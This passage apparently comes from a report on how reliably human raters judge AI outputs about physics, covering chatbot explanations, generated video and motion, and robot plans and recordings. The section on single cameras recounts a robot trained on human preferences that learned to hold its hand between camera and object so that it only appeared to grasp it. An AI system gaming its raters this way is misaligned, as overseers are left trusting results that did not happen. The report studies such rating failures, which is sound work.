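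The evidence on irrelevant technical detail is less consistent. Ammerman's *People Prefer Explanations That Refer to a More Fundamental Science* describes University of Pennsylvania research in which people preferred explanations that mentioned a more basic science, even when the detail was irrelevant. But three preregistered experiments in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025) failed to reproduce the effect. Hosking's team likewise found that raters' estimates of factual errors barely changed when models used long words and technical terms, so it is too early to assume that jargon misleads physics raters. Moreover, the psychology experiments measured satisfaction, and people can find an explanation satisfying without believing it is correct.

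Asking raters how sure they are would remove only some of these mistakes. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found in a fact-checking experiment that people's average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong.

### Caution about correct answers

One classroom study seems at first to contradict the evidence of overtrust. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, Suárez and González (2026) asked 20 trainee physics teachers to judge AI solutions to a problem about the electric field near a charged rod. Each student put the problem to a chatbot of their choice, mostly ChatGPT running GPT-5.4 mini, and read the solution once. All 20 solutions were correct, but no student accepted theirs straight away. Sixteen leaned towards accepting it but wanted to check one or two things first, and four did not accept it.

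Twelve of the students had not reached a consistent result of their own, and they had trouble following the mathematics in the AI's solution. The problem needs an integral over the length of the rod. For a rod of length L and total charge Q, the field component perpendicular to the rod, at distance d from one end, is:

E = kQ / (d√(d² + L²))

where k is Coulomb's constant. A rater who can't do the integral can still test the result in extreme cases. Far from the rod it should approach kQ/d², the field of a point charge, and very close to the rod it should approach kQ/(dL). The formula passes both tests. Unfortunately, so does the incorrect formula kQ/(d(d + L)), which gives a field 29% too weak when d equals L. Checks of this kind can expose many wrong answers, but they can't replace the derivation.

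None of the solutions in this study was wrong, so it can't show whether the students would have caught an error, or whether people have become better raters since 2023. A low false acceptance rate alone doesn't make a rater useful, because a rater who never accepts anything has a rate of zero.

The way the researchers asked the question also matters. The students could say that they leaned towards "valid" but wanted to check something, which is a sensible response to a long calculation. If those 16 responses count as acceptances, the students accepted 80% of correct solutions, not far from the 91% in Krupp and colleagues' study, and their false rejection rate was 20%. If only immediate acceptance counts, they accepted none, and the rate was 100%.

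The trainee teachers had also had more preparation than Krupp's students, who rated replies while trying to finish four Olympiad problems in half an hour. Before the researchers mentioned AI, each trainee had written down three things to look for in a valid solution and then spent about 75 minutes on the problem in a small group. This preparation may explain some of their caution, but the study had no comparison group without it. Many of the groups in Borse and colleagues' study had also solved a related problem first, and they still accepted a flawed solution because it looked good. Suárez and González suggest that students might accept a solution to an easier problem more readily.

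### Chatbot errors and student errors

Experienced physics teachers can also draw on their knowledge of common student mistakes. Some early chatbot errors resembled these mistakes, so a rater could look for them. This approach may work less well with newer models.

*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) compared three chatbots with 267 first-year physics students on a 21-question test about motion seen from different viewpoints. The test was not publicly available at the time, so its questions were unlikely to be in the chatbots' training data. Each chatbot answered every question 30 times. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, while the students averaged 62%. GPT-5.2 got this score with its reasoning mode off, and its average rose to about 85% with the mode on.

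In one question, a drone flies straight across a river while Alice passes on a boat. Students have to decide whether the drone's speed is greater for Alice or for someone sitting on a bridge. The drone and the boat move at right angles, so Alice observes a speed of √(v_drone² + v_boat²), which is greater than the drone's speed relative to the bridge. For example, if the drone flies at 4 m/s and the boat moves at 3 m/s, Alice observes a speed of 5 m/s.

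About 84% of the students answered correctly. GPT-5.2 was wrong in all 30 attempts, each time choosing the option that one can't tell without knowing the speeds. It misread the drawing and described the drone as moving partly in the boat's direction. If that were true, the drone's speed could be greater or smaller for Alice, and the model's answer would be correct. The model's score on this question stayed near zero even in reasoning mode.

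The chatbots' wrong answers tended to cluster on a single option, while the students' were more spread out. The most common wrong answer also often differed between chatbots and students. On seven questions, GPT-5.2 chose the same wrong option in more than 20% of its attempts, and that option was never the students' most common wrong answer. On four other questions, GPT-5.2 and the students had the same most common wrong answer, but GPT-5.2 chose it in at most 20% of attempts. Many of the test's questions rely on drawings, and misread drawings caused most of the errors, so purely written problems might show a different pattern.

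A rater who scans for familiar misconceptions could easily accept the drone answer, because its physics is sound. The answer misdescribes the scene, and the rater has to compare it with the drawing to find the error. Asking the chatbot again wouldn't reveal the error, since it makes the same mistake every time. If both answers in a preference pair contain that mistake, the rater's choice can only reflect other qualities, such as style.

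Raters' misconceptions still matter, but they may cause a different kind of damage. Raters who hold a popular misconception will accept a wrong chatbot answer that repeats it, and they are more likely to reject a correct answer that contradicts it.

### How model accuracy changes the mistakes

As in the earlier robot example, the balance between these two kinds of mistake depends on how often the model is right. Suppose raters accept 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, roughly in line with Krupp's students, and they judge 220 right answers and 780 wrong ones. They accept 198 of the right answers and 390 of the wrong ones, so 66% of the answers they accept are wrong. Only 22 of the 412 answers they reject are right.

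If the same raters grade 1,000 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, they accept 810 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so only 6% of the answers they accept are wrong. But they also reject 90 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so 64% of the answers they reject are right.

| Share of answers that are right | Answers accepted | Acceptances that are mistaken | Answers rejected | Rejections that are mistaken |
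|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 588 | 66% | 412 | 5% |
| 79% | 816 | 13% | 184 | 43% |
| 90% | 860 | 6% | 140 | 64% |
| 96% | 884 | 2% | 116 | 83% |

With these error rates, most rejections are mistaken once the model is right more than about 83% of the time. The raters' overall accuracy rises from 59% in the first row to 86% in the third, although they are no better at judging physics. In the third row, they would be right 90% of the time if they accepted every answer, but those ratings would be useless for training because they wouldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

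On ordinary textbook problems, current models are much closer to the lower rows of the table. In *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, Bralin and Rebello (2026) ran o4-mini five times on each of 1,203 problems from a standard university textbook. It was right about 90% of the time overall, with 96% on text-only problems and 79% on problems with images. GPT-5 marked the answers, and the researchers disagreed with 14 of the 600 marks they checked. Newer models probably do better on these problems. Every solution in Suárez and González's class was correct.

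Harder or vaguer problems can still make wrong answers more common. Borse's team tried three versions of the rotating-bowl problem, and o4-mini reached the correct numerical result only when the text fully specified the setup. Developers who collect ratings mainly on problems that are difficult for their model could therefore face many mistaken acceptances.

Textbook scores also overstate how often an explanation is right, because they depend only on the final answer. Tufino and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers too. On one question about liquid on a frictionless slope, Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly all 30 times but misdescribed the drawing in 23 of them. On a related question, GPT-5.2 once picked the right option after arguing that the water surface would be steeper than the slope, which is impossible in that setup. If one in ten correct answers came with a flawed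 explanation, a model that scored 90% would give a fully correct explanation only 81% of the time. With the same raters, the share of accepted explanations that are wrong would then double, from about 6% to 12%.

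## Ratings of generated video and motion

Raters judge a generated video by whether the event looks possible, because there is no argument to follow. People catch most blatant violations when everything else in the scene is correct. They are less reliable when a human figure moves gracefully but floats above the floor, or when the physics depends on something a camera can't record.

### Clips with known violations

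To measure how often viewers notice violations of physics, researchers need clips already known to be physically right or wrong. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,416 such clips, each about ten seconds long and made with a game engine. The clips come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle, and either keeps going straight or changes course. Going straight is correct on the clear path and impossible on the obstructed one, so raters can't succeed by always favouring the same movement.

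Raters first watched ten clips of possible events, then rated other clips from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible). Three people rated each clip, and the majority was right on 96.4% of the main set and 92.4% of a harder set with moving cameras and distracting objects, compared with 50% for guessing.

A single rater is probably somewhat less accurate than a majority of three, which is wrong on 3.6% of clips. Each rater would be wrong on about 11% of clips if raters err independently, but on only 3.6% if they all err on the same clips. The 3.6% also combines false acceptances and false rejections. Half of the clips are impossible, so the false acceptance rate could be as high as 7% if every mistake was an acceptance.

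| What the clip tests | Accuracy, fixed camera | Accuracy, moving camera |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an object appears from nowhere or vanishes | 100% | 99% |
| Whether an object changes its shape or structure | 97% | 90% |
| Whether an object's path has a gap | 99% | 94% |
| Whether an object passes through another | 96% | 95% |

Raters found changes of shape hardest to judge when the camera moved. Even a rigid object looks different from a new angle, so a rater has to work out whether the object itself changed shape or only the viewing angle did.

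People did far worse on an earlier version of the benchmark. For *IntPhys 2019*, Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018) paid 540 people on Mechanical Turk a dollar each to rate 40 short clips, which took about seven minutes. The average error rate was 18% when an object appeared or vanished in plain view and 30% when this happened behind a screen. The corresponding rates were 22% and 30% for changes of shape, and 28% and 47% for objects that jumped along their path.

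A jump behind a screen is hard to catch because the only clue is the timing. A ball rolling at 1 metre per second should take half a second to pass behind a screen 50 centimetres wide, and the viewer has to notice that it reappeared too early. When the objects were moving, people did no better than chance on these clips. (The paper's text attributes the near-chance result to visible objects, but its table shows that it belongs to hidden ones.)

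In some clips, an object vanished and later came back. In plain view, the second change gave viewers another chance to notice, and the error rate was 19%, compared with 24% for a single change. Behind a screen, the second change didn't help, and the error rates were 30% and 29%. The team suspects that people checked whether the number of objects was the same at the start and the end. A rater using that check would also accept a generated video in which a cup disappears behind a robot's arm and then returns.

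Majority voting doesn't explain the difference between the two benchmarks. If three people each err independently 30% of the time, their majority errs 22% of the time, but the majority in IntPhys 2 erred on less than 1% of clips about vanishing objects, even though those clips also hide the object for a while. The studies used different clips and raters, and raters paid a dollar for 40 clips may not have watched closely.

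Rating AI-generated video is harder than the task in either benchmark. The benchmark clips test whether viewers notice a ball passing through a brick, not whether they notice one falling 20% too slowly, and viewers tolerate quite large errors of speed. The game engine also renders everything else in the clips correctly. A generated video might distort a hand and a tabletop while breaking a law of motion, so 96% is probably close to the best that raters can do.

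### Choosing between generated human motions

The difference between looking right and being physically possible is clearest in computer-generated human motion, because one research team labelled motions using human choices and another labelled the same motions using a physics simulator.

*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) collected human choices among motions from two generators, MDM and FLAME. Raters saw four versions of an action, such as walking or throwing, side by side in clips of about two and a half seconds. One of ten raters judged each set, picking the best version for MDM and the worst for FLAME, whose motions were more alike. Raters could also answer that all four were good or all four were bad, and they didn't see the text prompt.

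Raters had written guidance to choose the most natural and reasonable motion. It included examples of unacceptable motion, such as a hand sunk into a leg, a body tilted too far to keep its balance, and a figure that drifts instead of walking, so raters knew to watch for physical errors. They had to pass a pilot test, and an expert checked a tenth of each batch and sent the batch back if more than 10% of those answers were wrong. Raters answered 18,260 questions this way. In a separate test, all ten raters made the same choice on 82% of questions, so adding more raters would have changed few results.

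The team turned each answer into three preference pairs and trained a reward model called MotionCritic on the MDM pairs, using the Bradley–Terry method described earlier. MotionCritic predicted the human choice 85% of the time on MDM pairs left out of training, and 80% of the time when the test choices came from different raters than the training choices.

It is less clear how well MotionCritic predicts choices between FLAME's motions. Wang and colleagues report 81%, while Zhao and colleagues report 68% in their later work on PP-Motion, which used the same dataset. The two papers give almost identical results for five other measures on the FLAME set, so the difference must come from how they ran or tested MotionCritic.

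### Measuring the distance to a possible motion

Zhao and colleagues labelled the motions again, this time with the simulator IsaacGym, in which a neural network controls a humanoid body. The network moves the body to imitate each generated motion. Gravity and contact forces act on the body, so the imitation obeys the simulator's physics even when the generated motion doesn't.

The network learns by reinforcement learning. At each moment it receives a reward for staying close to the target:

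r = w₁e^(−100‖Δp‖) + w₂e^(−10‖Δq‖) + w₃e^(−0.1‖Δv‖) + w₄e^(−0.1‖Δω‖)

Here Δp, Δq, Δv and Δω are the differences between the imitation and the target in position, rotation, velocity and angular velocity, and the four w's are weights. Each exponential equals 1 for a perfect match and shrinks towards 0 as the difference grows. The team first trained the network on the whole dataset and then tuned it separately on each motion to bring the imitation closer. The physical error is the distance that remains:

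e = ‖x − x′‖

where x is the generated motion and x′ is the imitation. For example, if a figure walks normally but floats 3 centimetres above the floor, the simulated body can copy the walk at floor level, and the error is small. If the figure leans too far to stay upright, the body has to change its posture or fall, and the error is larger.

MotionCritic's scores correlate only weakly with this measure of physical fidelity. The linear correlation is 0.33 on the MDM set and 0.15 on the FLAME set, so one score accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other on MDM and 2% on FLAME. Comparing only the order of the scores gives a higher correlation of 0.28 on FLAME.

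These correlations don't directly measure how often raters were wrong. MotionCritic only approximates the raters' judgments, and the raters never compared motions from different groups of four. A more direct test would count how often the motion that raters preferred also needed the smaller correction. Zhao and colleagues give examples but no such count.

In one example, raters preferred a figure that floats. In another, they preferred one that sinks into the ground and whose feet slide when they should be planted. The rejected motion in each pair looks worse on screen but is more plausible when simulated. Raters saw only a flat video, and a small gap under a foot may be invisible from some camera angles, like the gap between two colliding balls in O'Sullivan's experiments.

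Simple formulas that each measure one fault give some indication of how common this is, which hand-picked examples can't. On the MDM set, a formula for floating predicted the human choice 55% of the time, one for sliding feet 52%, and one for ground penetration 51%, where guessing would give 50%. Yet the floating formula agreed with the simulator better than MotionCritic did, with correlations of 0.38 on the MDM set and 0.48 on the FLAME set. Raters apparently gave floating little weight, although they had been warned about drifting figures in the guidance.

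The raters took some account of the ground. Wang and colleagues tested a different measure of the person's contact with it, and that measure predicted 72% of the choices. The formulas are also crude, and some depend heavily on a chosen threshold.

MotionCritic also doesn't score real movement higher than generated movement. It gave recordings of real people in the HumanAct12 dataset an average score of −2.22 and MDM's generated motions an average of −2.08, a negligible difference given that scores within each set had a standard deviation of nearly 5. Wang and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring recordings contained errors of the kind that can make real people appear to break the laws of physics.

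### Whether the simulator is a fair judge

A scoring model can be trained to track physical accuracy and still predict human preferences. Zhao and colleagues trained one, PP-Motion, on both the human choices and the simulator's labels. Its scores had a correlation with simulated fidelity of 0.73 on the MDM set and 0.66 on the FLAME set. It also predicted human choices at least as well as MotionCritic did, matching 85.2% of them on the MDM set, compared with MotionCritic's 85.1%, and 68.8% on the FLAME set, compared with 67.7%.

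According to the paper, this suggests that physical labels can improve the fit to human perception. But on the MDM set the improvement is about six pairs out of roughly 5,800, so it is safer to conclude that the labels did not worsen the fit.

The two goals are compatible partly because the predicted choices depend only on score differences within a group of four, so a model can raise or lower all four scores together to fit the simulator's labels better. It can therefore fit both the raters' choices and the simulator's labels even if the raters did not notice which motions were feasible.

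The simulator's labels also contain errors. When the team tuned the controlling network on individual motions, the average distance between the simulated joints and their targets in the FLAME set fell from 69 to 54 millimetres. The generated motions hadn't changed, so at least 22% of the original error came from poor imitation rather than impossible physics. Better tuning might reduce the error further, so each label is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest physically possible motion.

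Recordings of real people would help separate these causes. Since the people really moved that way, any correction would have to come from the network, the simulated body or the recording equipment. Zhao and colleagues don't report this comparison.

Missing objects could also make natural motions fail in the simulator. The actions in the dataset include sitting and lifting a dumbbell, and if the simulator contains only a body and a floor, a figure sitting on an absent chair will fall. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with MotionCritic, which gave very low scores to some real recordings because the objects people were using had been left out, so the people seemed to defy gravity.

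Even a perfect simulator could show only whether a motion is physically possible. A person can stagger across a room with both arms twisted behind their back, but an animator who asked for a normal walk would be right to reject that motion.

### Separate scores for one video

In *PhysicsLENS*, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) had people rate different qualities of generated video separately. They gave four video generators the opening frame of a robot scene with a written description and task, and people rated the 439 resulting clips on up to three scales. The physical plausibility scale, from 1 to 4, covers only what is visible, such as contact and motion. Task completion is a yes-or-no question about the end of the clip. The third scale, also from 1 to 4, measures whether the clip shows a property that the prompt stated but the opening frame doesn't reveal, and it applies to 119 clips.

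One such prompt described the tea in an ordinary teapot as thick, like molasses. All four generators produced a plausible pour that didn't match the description. One poured the tea like water and received the highest plausibility rating.

Counting a rating of 3 or 4 as a pass on each scale divides the 119 clips as follows:

| | Showed the stated property | Didn't show it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
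| Looked plausible | 13 | 34 | 47 |
| Looked implausible | 15 | 57 | 72 |
| Total | 28 | 91 | 119 |

Ratings on the two scales conflicted for 49 clips, or 41%. Keeping only the plausible-looking clips would retain 34 that didn't show the stated property and discard 15 that did. In one of those 15, an extremely heavy tape dispenser correctly stays in place, but the robot's hand passes through it.

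The property appeared in 28% of plausible clips and 21% of implausible ones. The gap is small largely because of one generator, MAGI, whose robots often barely moved. MAGI produced 21 of the 47 plausible clips, and none of those 21 showed the property. Among the other three generators, half of the plausible clips showed it, compared with fewer than a quarter of the implausible ones.

MAGI's results also show why task completion needs its own score. On these prompts, MAGI had the highest average plausibility, 3.1 out of 4, but completed only 7% of its tasks. HunyuanVideo 1.5 averaged 2.2 for plausibility and completed 72%. A rating of visible physics alone would rank MAGI first, because a robot that stands still makes few visible mistakes.

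Each clip was rated only once, by a member of the research team, so there is no way to tell how much the results depend on who rated which clip. Most of the raters were graduate students in computer science. A low score on the third scale can mean either that the clip contradicts the property or that it never includes an action that would reveal it. Many of MAGI's clips probably lack such an action. The tea clips clearly contradict the property, since the liquid was poured and flowed too easily.

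### Properties that a clip can't show

Some physical properties are invisible in a still image but become visible once something happens. Friction is one example. A block that slides across a level floor at speed v stops after a distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 2 metres per second, the block slides about half a metre if μ is 0.4 and about two metres if μ is 0.1. Both clips are physically possible. A rater can call one of them wrong only if the prompt or the scene indicates how slippery the floor is.

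Mass is harder to judge because it doesn't appear in the formula for sliding distance. A 1 kg block and a 10 kg block with the same starting speed and coefficient of friction slide the same distance, so even a perfect measurement of the motion wouldn't reveal their masses. A collision reveals only the ratio of the two objects' masses.

The force needed to keep each block moving at a steady speed does depend on its mass. It is μmg, or about 4 newtons for the lighter block and 39 newtons for the heavier one if μ is 0.4. Suppose a robot arm can push with at most 20 newtons. A video of the arm pushing a block slowly across the floor would look the same for either block, but the arm could move only the lighter one. A rater who knows neither the block's mass nor the arm's strength can judge the clip's physical plausibility but not its physical feasibility.

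Temperature can leave even less visible trace. A steel pan at 200°C looks like a cold one, so a video of someone resting a bare hand on it may seem ordinary. Steam or melting butter would show that the pan is hot, but only if the scene includes them. PhysicsLENS covers viscosity, surface condition, elasticity and mass, but not temperature.

Milkey and colleagues compared their benchmark with 14 other benchmarks and evaluation methods, including VideoPhy-2, which also uses human ratings. They found none that tested properties stated in the prompt but absent from the opening frame. A rater who sees a clip without its prompt can't tell whether the clip contradicts such a property. Showing the prompt helps only if the clip contains an event that reveals the property, such as a pour for viscosity or a bounce for elasticity.

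### Visual quality and physics scores

Raters may also give a video a higher physics score because it looks good, but none of these studies tests that directly. Wang and colleagues asked raters to pick one motion as the most natural, visually pleasing and free of artefacts, so a rater who chose an elegant floating figure over a clumsy grounded one may have noticed the floating and decided that elegance mattered more.

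IntPhys 2 results suggest that realistic scenery alone doesn't distract people much. The raters' majority vote was 96% accurate for plain scenes with colourful shapes, 98% for textured shapes against more varied backgrounds, and 96% for realistic objects in complex settings. But the same engine rendered all these clips cleanly, so they differ in complexity more than in quality.

To test properly whether appearance affects ratings of physics, researchers would render the same motion twice, once with good lighting and textures and once with poor ones, and ask raters only about the physics. Any difference in scores would come from appearance. Hosking's team found a comparable effect in text, where raters reported more factual errors in irrelevant answers. A similar effect may well occur with video, but its size is unknown.

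## Ratings of robot plans and robot behaviour

A written plan describes what a robot should do but gives the rater little information about the room, the robot's body or the result. A recording shows a real attempt, but only from a particular camera's view and without the forces involved. Even a careful rater can therefore accept a plan that no robot could follow, or a failed run that looks successful on screen.

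### Plans that read well but don't run

Huang and colleagues asked ten raters whether written plans would complete 88 household tasks, such as eating breakfast or brushing teeth. GPT-3, a language model now far out of date, wrote some of the plans, and people wrote the others. The team also tested whether every step could be carried out in VirtualHome, a simulated household.

| Plans | Called correct by raters | Executable in VirtualHome |
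|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, as written | 78% | 8% |
| GPT-3, converted to permitted actions | 66% | 73% |
| Written by people | 70% | 100% |

Raters accepted at least 76% of the GPT-3 plans that failed to run in VirtualHome, but much of this disagreement has causes other than rater error. VirtualHome accepts only set phrases, so it rejects "I first walk to the bedroom" where it expects "walk to bedroom", and "open TV" where it expects "switch on TV". A rater who accepts such wording hasn't made a mistake about the physical world.

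Raters also judged plans by a more lenient standard than the simulator. They were asked whether the steps could complete the task in "any reasonable scenario", and were told to use their first intuition. For example, a plan for pouring milk that omits opening the fridge meets this standard, because the milk could already be on the counter. The simulator, by contrast, tested each plan in seven particular homes.

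The human-written plans have a different weakness. People composed them in a graphical tool with a limited set of actions, and many are incomplete. One plan for brushing teeth ends when the person picks up the toothbrush, and one for changing the sheets ends with picking up a pillow. Raters who rejected such plans were probably right. In an earlier evaluation of 100 human-written VirtualHome programs, people judged only 64% of them complete.

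Raters also differed in strictness. On average they accepted 78% of GPT-3's plans, with a standard error of 6.4 percentage points across the ten raters, which implies a standard deviation between raters of about 20 points (6.4 × √10). One rater might have accepted 58% of the plans and another 98%. That spread is large compared with the 8-point gap between GPT-3 and the human writers, so the gap is weak evidence that GPT-3's plans were better.

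But some approvals were real mistakes. Smaller models such as GPT-2 often left out common-sense steps or merely rephrased the task. One plan for "Go to sleep" had only one step, "Go to bed". Huang and colleagues say such plans sometimes misled raters, who may have taken the missing steps for granted.

To make GPT-3's plans run, the team replaced each step, as the model wrote it, with the closest permitted action, and gave the model an example plan for a similar task. Executability rose to 73%, but raters liked the plans less. Some plans stopped too early, including another toothbrushing plan that ended before the brushing. Readers may notice a missing ending more easily than a missing middle step, because they can infer the middle step from the ones after it.

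### Showing only the steps that work

When a plan failed partway through, *CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) showed raters only the steps before the failure. Five people recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, judged whether those steps completed the task. If a plan failed at a closed fridge, they would see little more than a walk to the kitchen, so they would not have to notice that the fridge was closed.

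When a step in a plan fails because some condition isn't met, CAPE repairs the plan by prompting a language model with a description of the error to get a corrective step. In VirtualHome, 96% of the plans from CAPE's best version could run, and raters called 50% correct. When a version of SayCan was given perfect information about which actions were possible, all of its plans could run, but raters called only 29% correct.

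The team also tested Huang's method and got a correctness score of 38%, compared with 66% for the converted GPT-3 plans in the original study. In both studies, about 73% of the plans were executable. Cutting plans off would explain part of the drop. If raters approved 66% of the plans that ran to the end and rejected all the others, their approval rate would be about 48% (0.66 × 0.73). The remaining 10 points may come from differences in the tasks, models and raters.

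This protocol catches only failures the software can detect, such as a closed door or a full hand. Both teams assumed the robot could perform each permitted action, such as grabbing a cup, whenever the conditions for that action were met. A plan could therefore pass the software check and satisfy the raters, then fail because the cup was too heavy.

Raters disagreed about robot plans even when every step was executable. Raman's team collected ratings of plans for Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm, covering six tasks in two settings each. One version of CAPE, the team's planning method, produced only executable plans, and raters called them correct half the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.12. When verdicts split evenly, two raters agree 50% of the time by chance, so this kappa means that they agreed about 56% of the time. They may have disagreed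 partly because some tasks, such as preparing for a run on a warm day, have no obvious end point.

### Checking a breakfast plan

GPT-3's plan for "Breakfast" in Huang's study shows how much a rater has to check. The plan was to walk to the kitchen, find cereal, pour cereal into a bowl, pour milk into the bowl, walk to the living room, sit on the couch and eat the cereal. VirtualHome simulates a person, but suppose a one-armed robot has to follow the first five steps and bring the breakfast to someone on the couch.

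The plan sounds sensible, but it leaves out several preconditions, the conditions that must hold before a step can work. The robot never picks up the cereal, finds a bowl, opens the fridge or takes out the milk. It also never picks up the full bowl, so a robot that followed the plan literally would reach the living room without the breakfast.

The order of the existing steps is fine, but the missing steps must also happen in a certain order. The robot has only one arm, so it must put the cereal down before it can open the fridge. A rater who mentally adds "open the fridge" might not notice that the robot's hand is full.

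Reach depends on the robot and the kitchen. Suppose the arm is 0.85 metres long and its shoulder is 0.7 metres above the floor. If a counter keeps the shoulder half a metre away from the shelf, the highest point the arm can reach is

0.7 + √(0.85² − 0.5²) = 1.39 metres

Cereal on a shelf at 1.5 metres would be out of reach, although most adults could take it without thinking.

Next, the robot has to grip the milk. Two fingers that press on opposite sides of a carton with force N can hold it up if

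2μN ≥ mg

where μ is the coefficient of friction and m is the carton's mass. A 1 kg carton needs about 12 newtons from each finger if μ is 0.4. If condensation lowers μ to 0.2, it needs about 25 newtons, and a gripper that can't press that hard will drop it.

The load on the arm also depends on how far it reaches. The same carton exerts a turning force of 2.9 newton-metres on the shoulder when the arm holds it 0.3 metres away, and 7.8 newton-metres at 0.8 metres. An arm might therefore lift the carton close to the robot's body but not at the back of the fridge.

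Finally, the robot has to carry the bowl without spilling the milk. When a bowl accelerates sideways at a, the milk's surface tilts to a slope of a/g. At 2 metres per second squared, the milk in a bowl 15 centimetres wide rises about 1.5 centimetres at one edge, and sloshing can push it higher. The words "walk to the living room" don't specify how fast to start or stop.

A rater who reads a plan slowly can notice that the robot uses an object it never picked up, or tries to pick one up when its hand is already full. But whether the robot can reach, grip and carry the object depends on facts that the plan doesn't contain, so even an engineer could only guess. A yes-or-no rating doesn't record which of these things the rater checked.

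### Choosing between two plans

These difficulties remain when raters are asked for a comparison. In *Making VLMs More Robot-Friendly* (Park, Fisher and colleagues, 2025), vision-language models criticised and revised their own robot plans. Three people compared the original plan with the revised one in 30 cases, choosing one or calling a tie on each of five criteria.

| Criterion | All three raters agreed | Brennan–Prediger coefficient |
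|---|---|---|
| Covers the request | 60% | 0.750 |
| Steps in a sensible order | 43% | 0.475 |
| Complete and detailed | 40% | 0.425 |
| Fits the pictured scene | 50% | 0.575 |
| Better overall | 27% | 0.250 |

The percentages are raw shares of the 30 cases, with no correction for chance. If everyone had answered at random, all three raters would have agreed about 11% of the time. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient does correct for chance. With three possible answers, it is

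(P − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

where P is the average agreement between two raters.

The two columns are consistent for overall quality. A coefficient of 0.25 corresponds to P = 0.5. The same P results if all three raters agreed in eight of the 30 cases (27%), two agreed in 21, and none agreed in one, since (8 + 21/3)/30 = 0.5.

For the other criteria, the reported percentages and coefficients are inconsistent. All three raters agreed on fit to the scene in 15 cases. Even if two of them agreed in each of the other 15, P would be 0.67 and the coefficient 0.5, which is less than the reported 0.575. The remaining three coefficients are also too high for their percentages, so one of the columns may contain an error. The low agreement on overall quality is the most reliable of these results, although 30 cases is a small sample.

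Raters may have disagreed about overall quality without misreading the plans, because some cared more about detail and others more about order. The revisions tended to add detail, sometimes at the expense of order. On photographs of real places, GPT-4o, the team's automatic judge, rated the revised plans from one model, Gemma 12B, more complete than the originals in 91% of cases and less complete in 6%. It rated the original better on order in 51% of cases and the revision better in 31%.

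The order of steps in a physical task can matter a great deal. One original plan for filling a bucket listed turning on the water before positioning the hose. Park and colleagues note that this plan seemed clear enough at first glance.

A better plan can still fail. When Gemma 12B's plans were used to arrange six blocks in a simulator, the original plans succeeded 16% of the time and the revised ones 45%. A preference pair records which plan is better, but not whether either plan would work.

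### What a single camera hides

A recording removes some of this guesswork because the robot has already tried the task, but the rater can still misjudge what happened. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on people's choices between short clips. OpenAI's 2017 account of the work describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

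If some of a robot's movements happen to look like a grasp and raters reward them, training makes those movements more common, even if the robot has no intention to deceive. A later section covers the theory of raters who see only part of a scene.

The geometry is simple. A camera records the direction of each point but not its distance, so a gap directly along the line of sight is invisible. If a distant camera moves around the object by an angle θ, a gap of length g appears in the picture as a sideways gap of

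g sin θ

A 5-centimetre gap between hand and object is invisible from straight in front. It looks like 0.9 centimetres from 10 degrees to the side, 3.5 centimetres from 45 degrees and the full 5 centimetres from 90 degrees. A small change of camera angle may therefore not reveal the gap, but a second camera at right angles to the first would show it clearly.

A second camera helps less if something blocks its view too. Gripper fingers often cover the point where they touch the object, so the rater has to infer contact from what happens next. If the object rises with the gripper and stays in place between the fingers, the grasp is probably real. But if the clip ends before the lift, a real grasp and an apparent one may look the same.

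A camera on a robot's wrist shows the space between the fingers but misses much of the room. The robots in *RoboArena* have a wrist camera and at least one external camera. The raters set up the objects and run the robot themselves, so unlike people who label a recording later, they can walk round the table to check a doubtful grasp.

### Playback speed and near-success

Speeding up a video saves the rater time but changes the apparent physics. At k times normal speed, velocities look k times as large and accelerations k² times as large. An object takes 0.32 seconds to fall half a metre. At four times normal speed, the fall lasts 0.08 seconds on screen and appears to happen under 16 times normal gravity.

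Speeding up a video can hide short events. If an object slips in the gripper for a tenth of a second, the slip lasts 25 milliseconds at four times normal speed. A video at 30 frames per second shows a new frame only every 33 milliseconds, so the slip could fall between two frames, and the rater would see a secure grip before and after it. Slowing the video down makes the slip easier to see but also makes a hard impact look gentle.

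Near-successes are hard to rate even at normal speed. A drawer can look shut without having latched, and a cup that is upright when the clip ends may be about to tip off the edge of the table. Lee and Wagenmaker created examples of partial success from videos of robots completing tasks. For some, they kept the video and changed the instruction so that the robot's actions almost matched it. For others, they cut off the end of the video.

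A rater who watches closely but skims the instruction might accept the first kind of example, because the robot does complete a task. The second kind should reveal when a rater recognises the task early and assumes that the robot finished it. The test set contains 2,831 clips with human-verified scores from 1 to 5, so a rater can at least distinguish a near miss from a robot that never touched the object.

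Raters can also disagree about a run because they define success differently. RoboArena raters give a progress score from 0 to 100 based on the most progress the robot made at any point. If a robot puts a block in a bowl and then knocks the bowl over, the run could still get a high score, but a rater who judges only the final state should fail it. *RoboJev* (2026), a paper on training a model to detect success in robot videos, notes that existing datasets differ in viewpoint and in their success and failure labels. A developer who merges such datasets could give the reward model opposite labels for the same outcome, even if every rater followed their own instructions.

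### What raters believe the robot can do

Raters can disagree about which of two successful runs is better, because they may also consider what the robot would do next time. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. Even if both recordings end safely, a rater who trusts the car will prefer the short road, while one who expects it to swerve will prefer the long one.

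The paper adapts the formula for preference pairs to include this expectation:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α(S_A − S_B))

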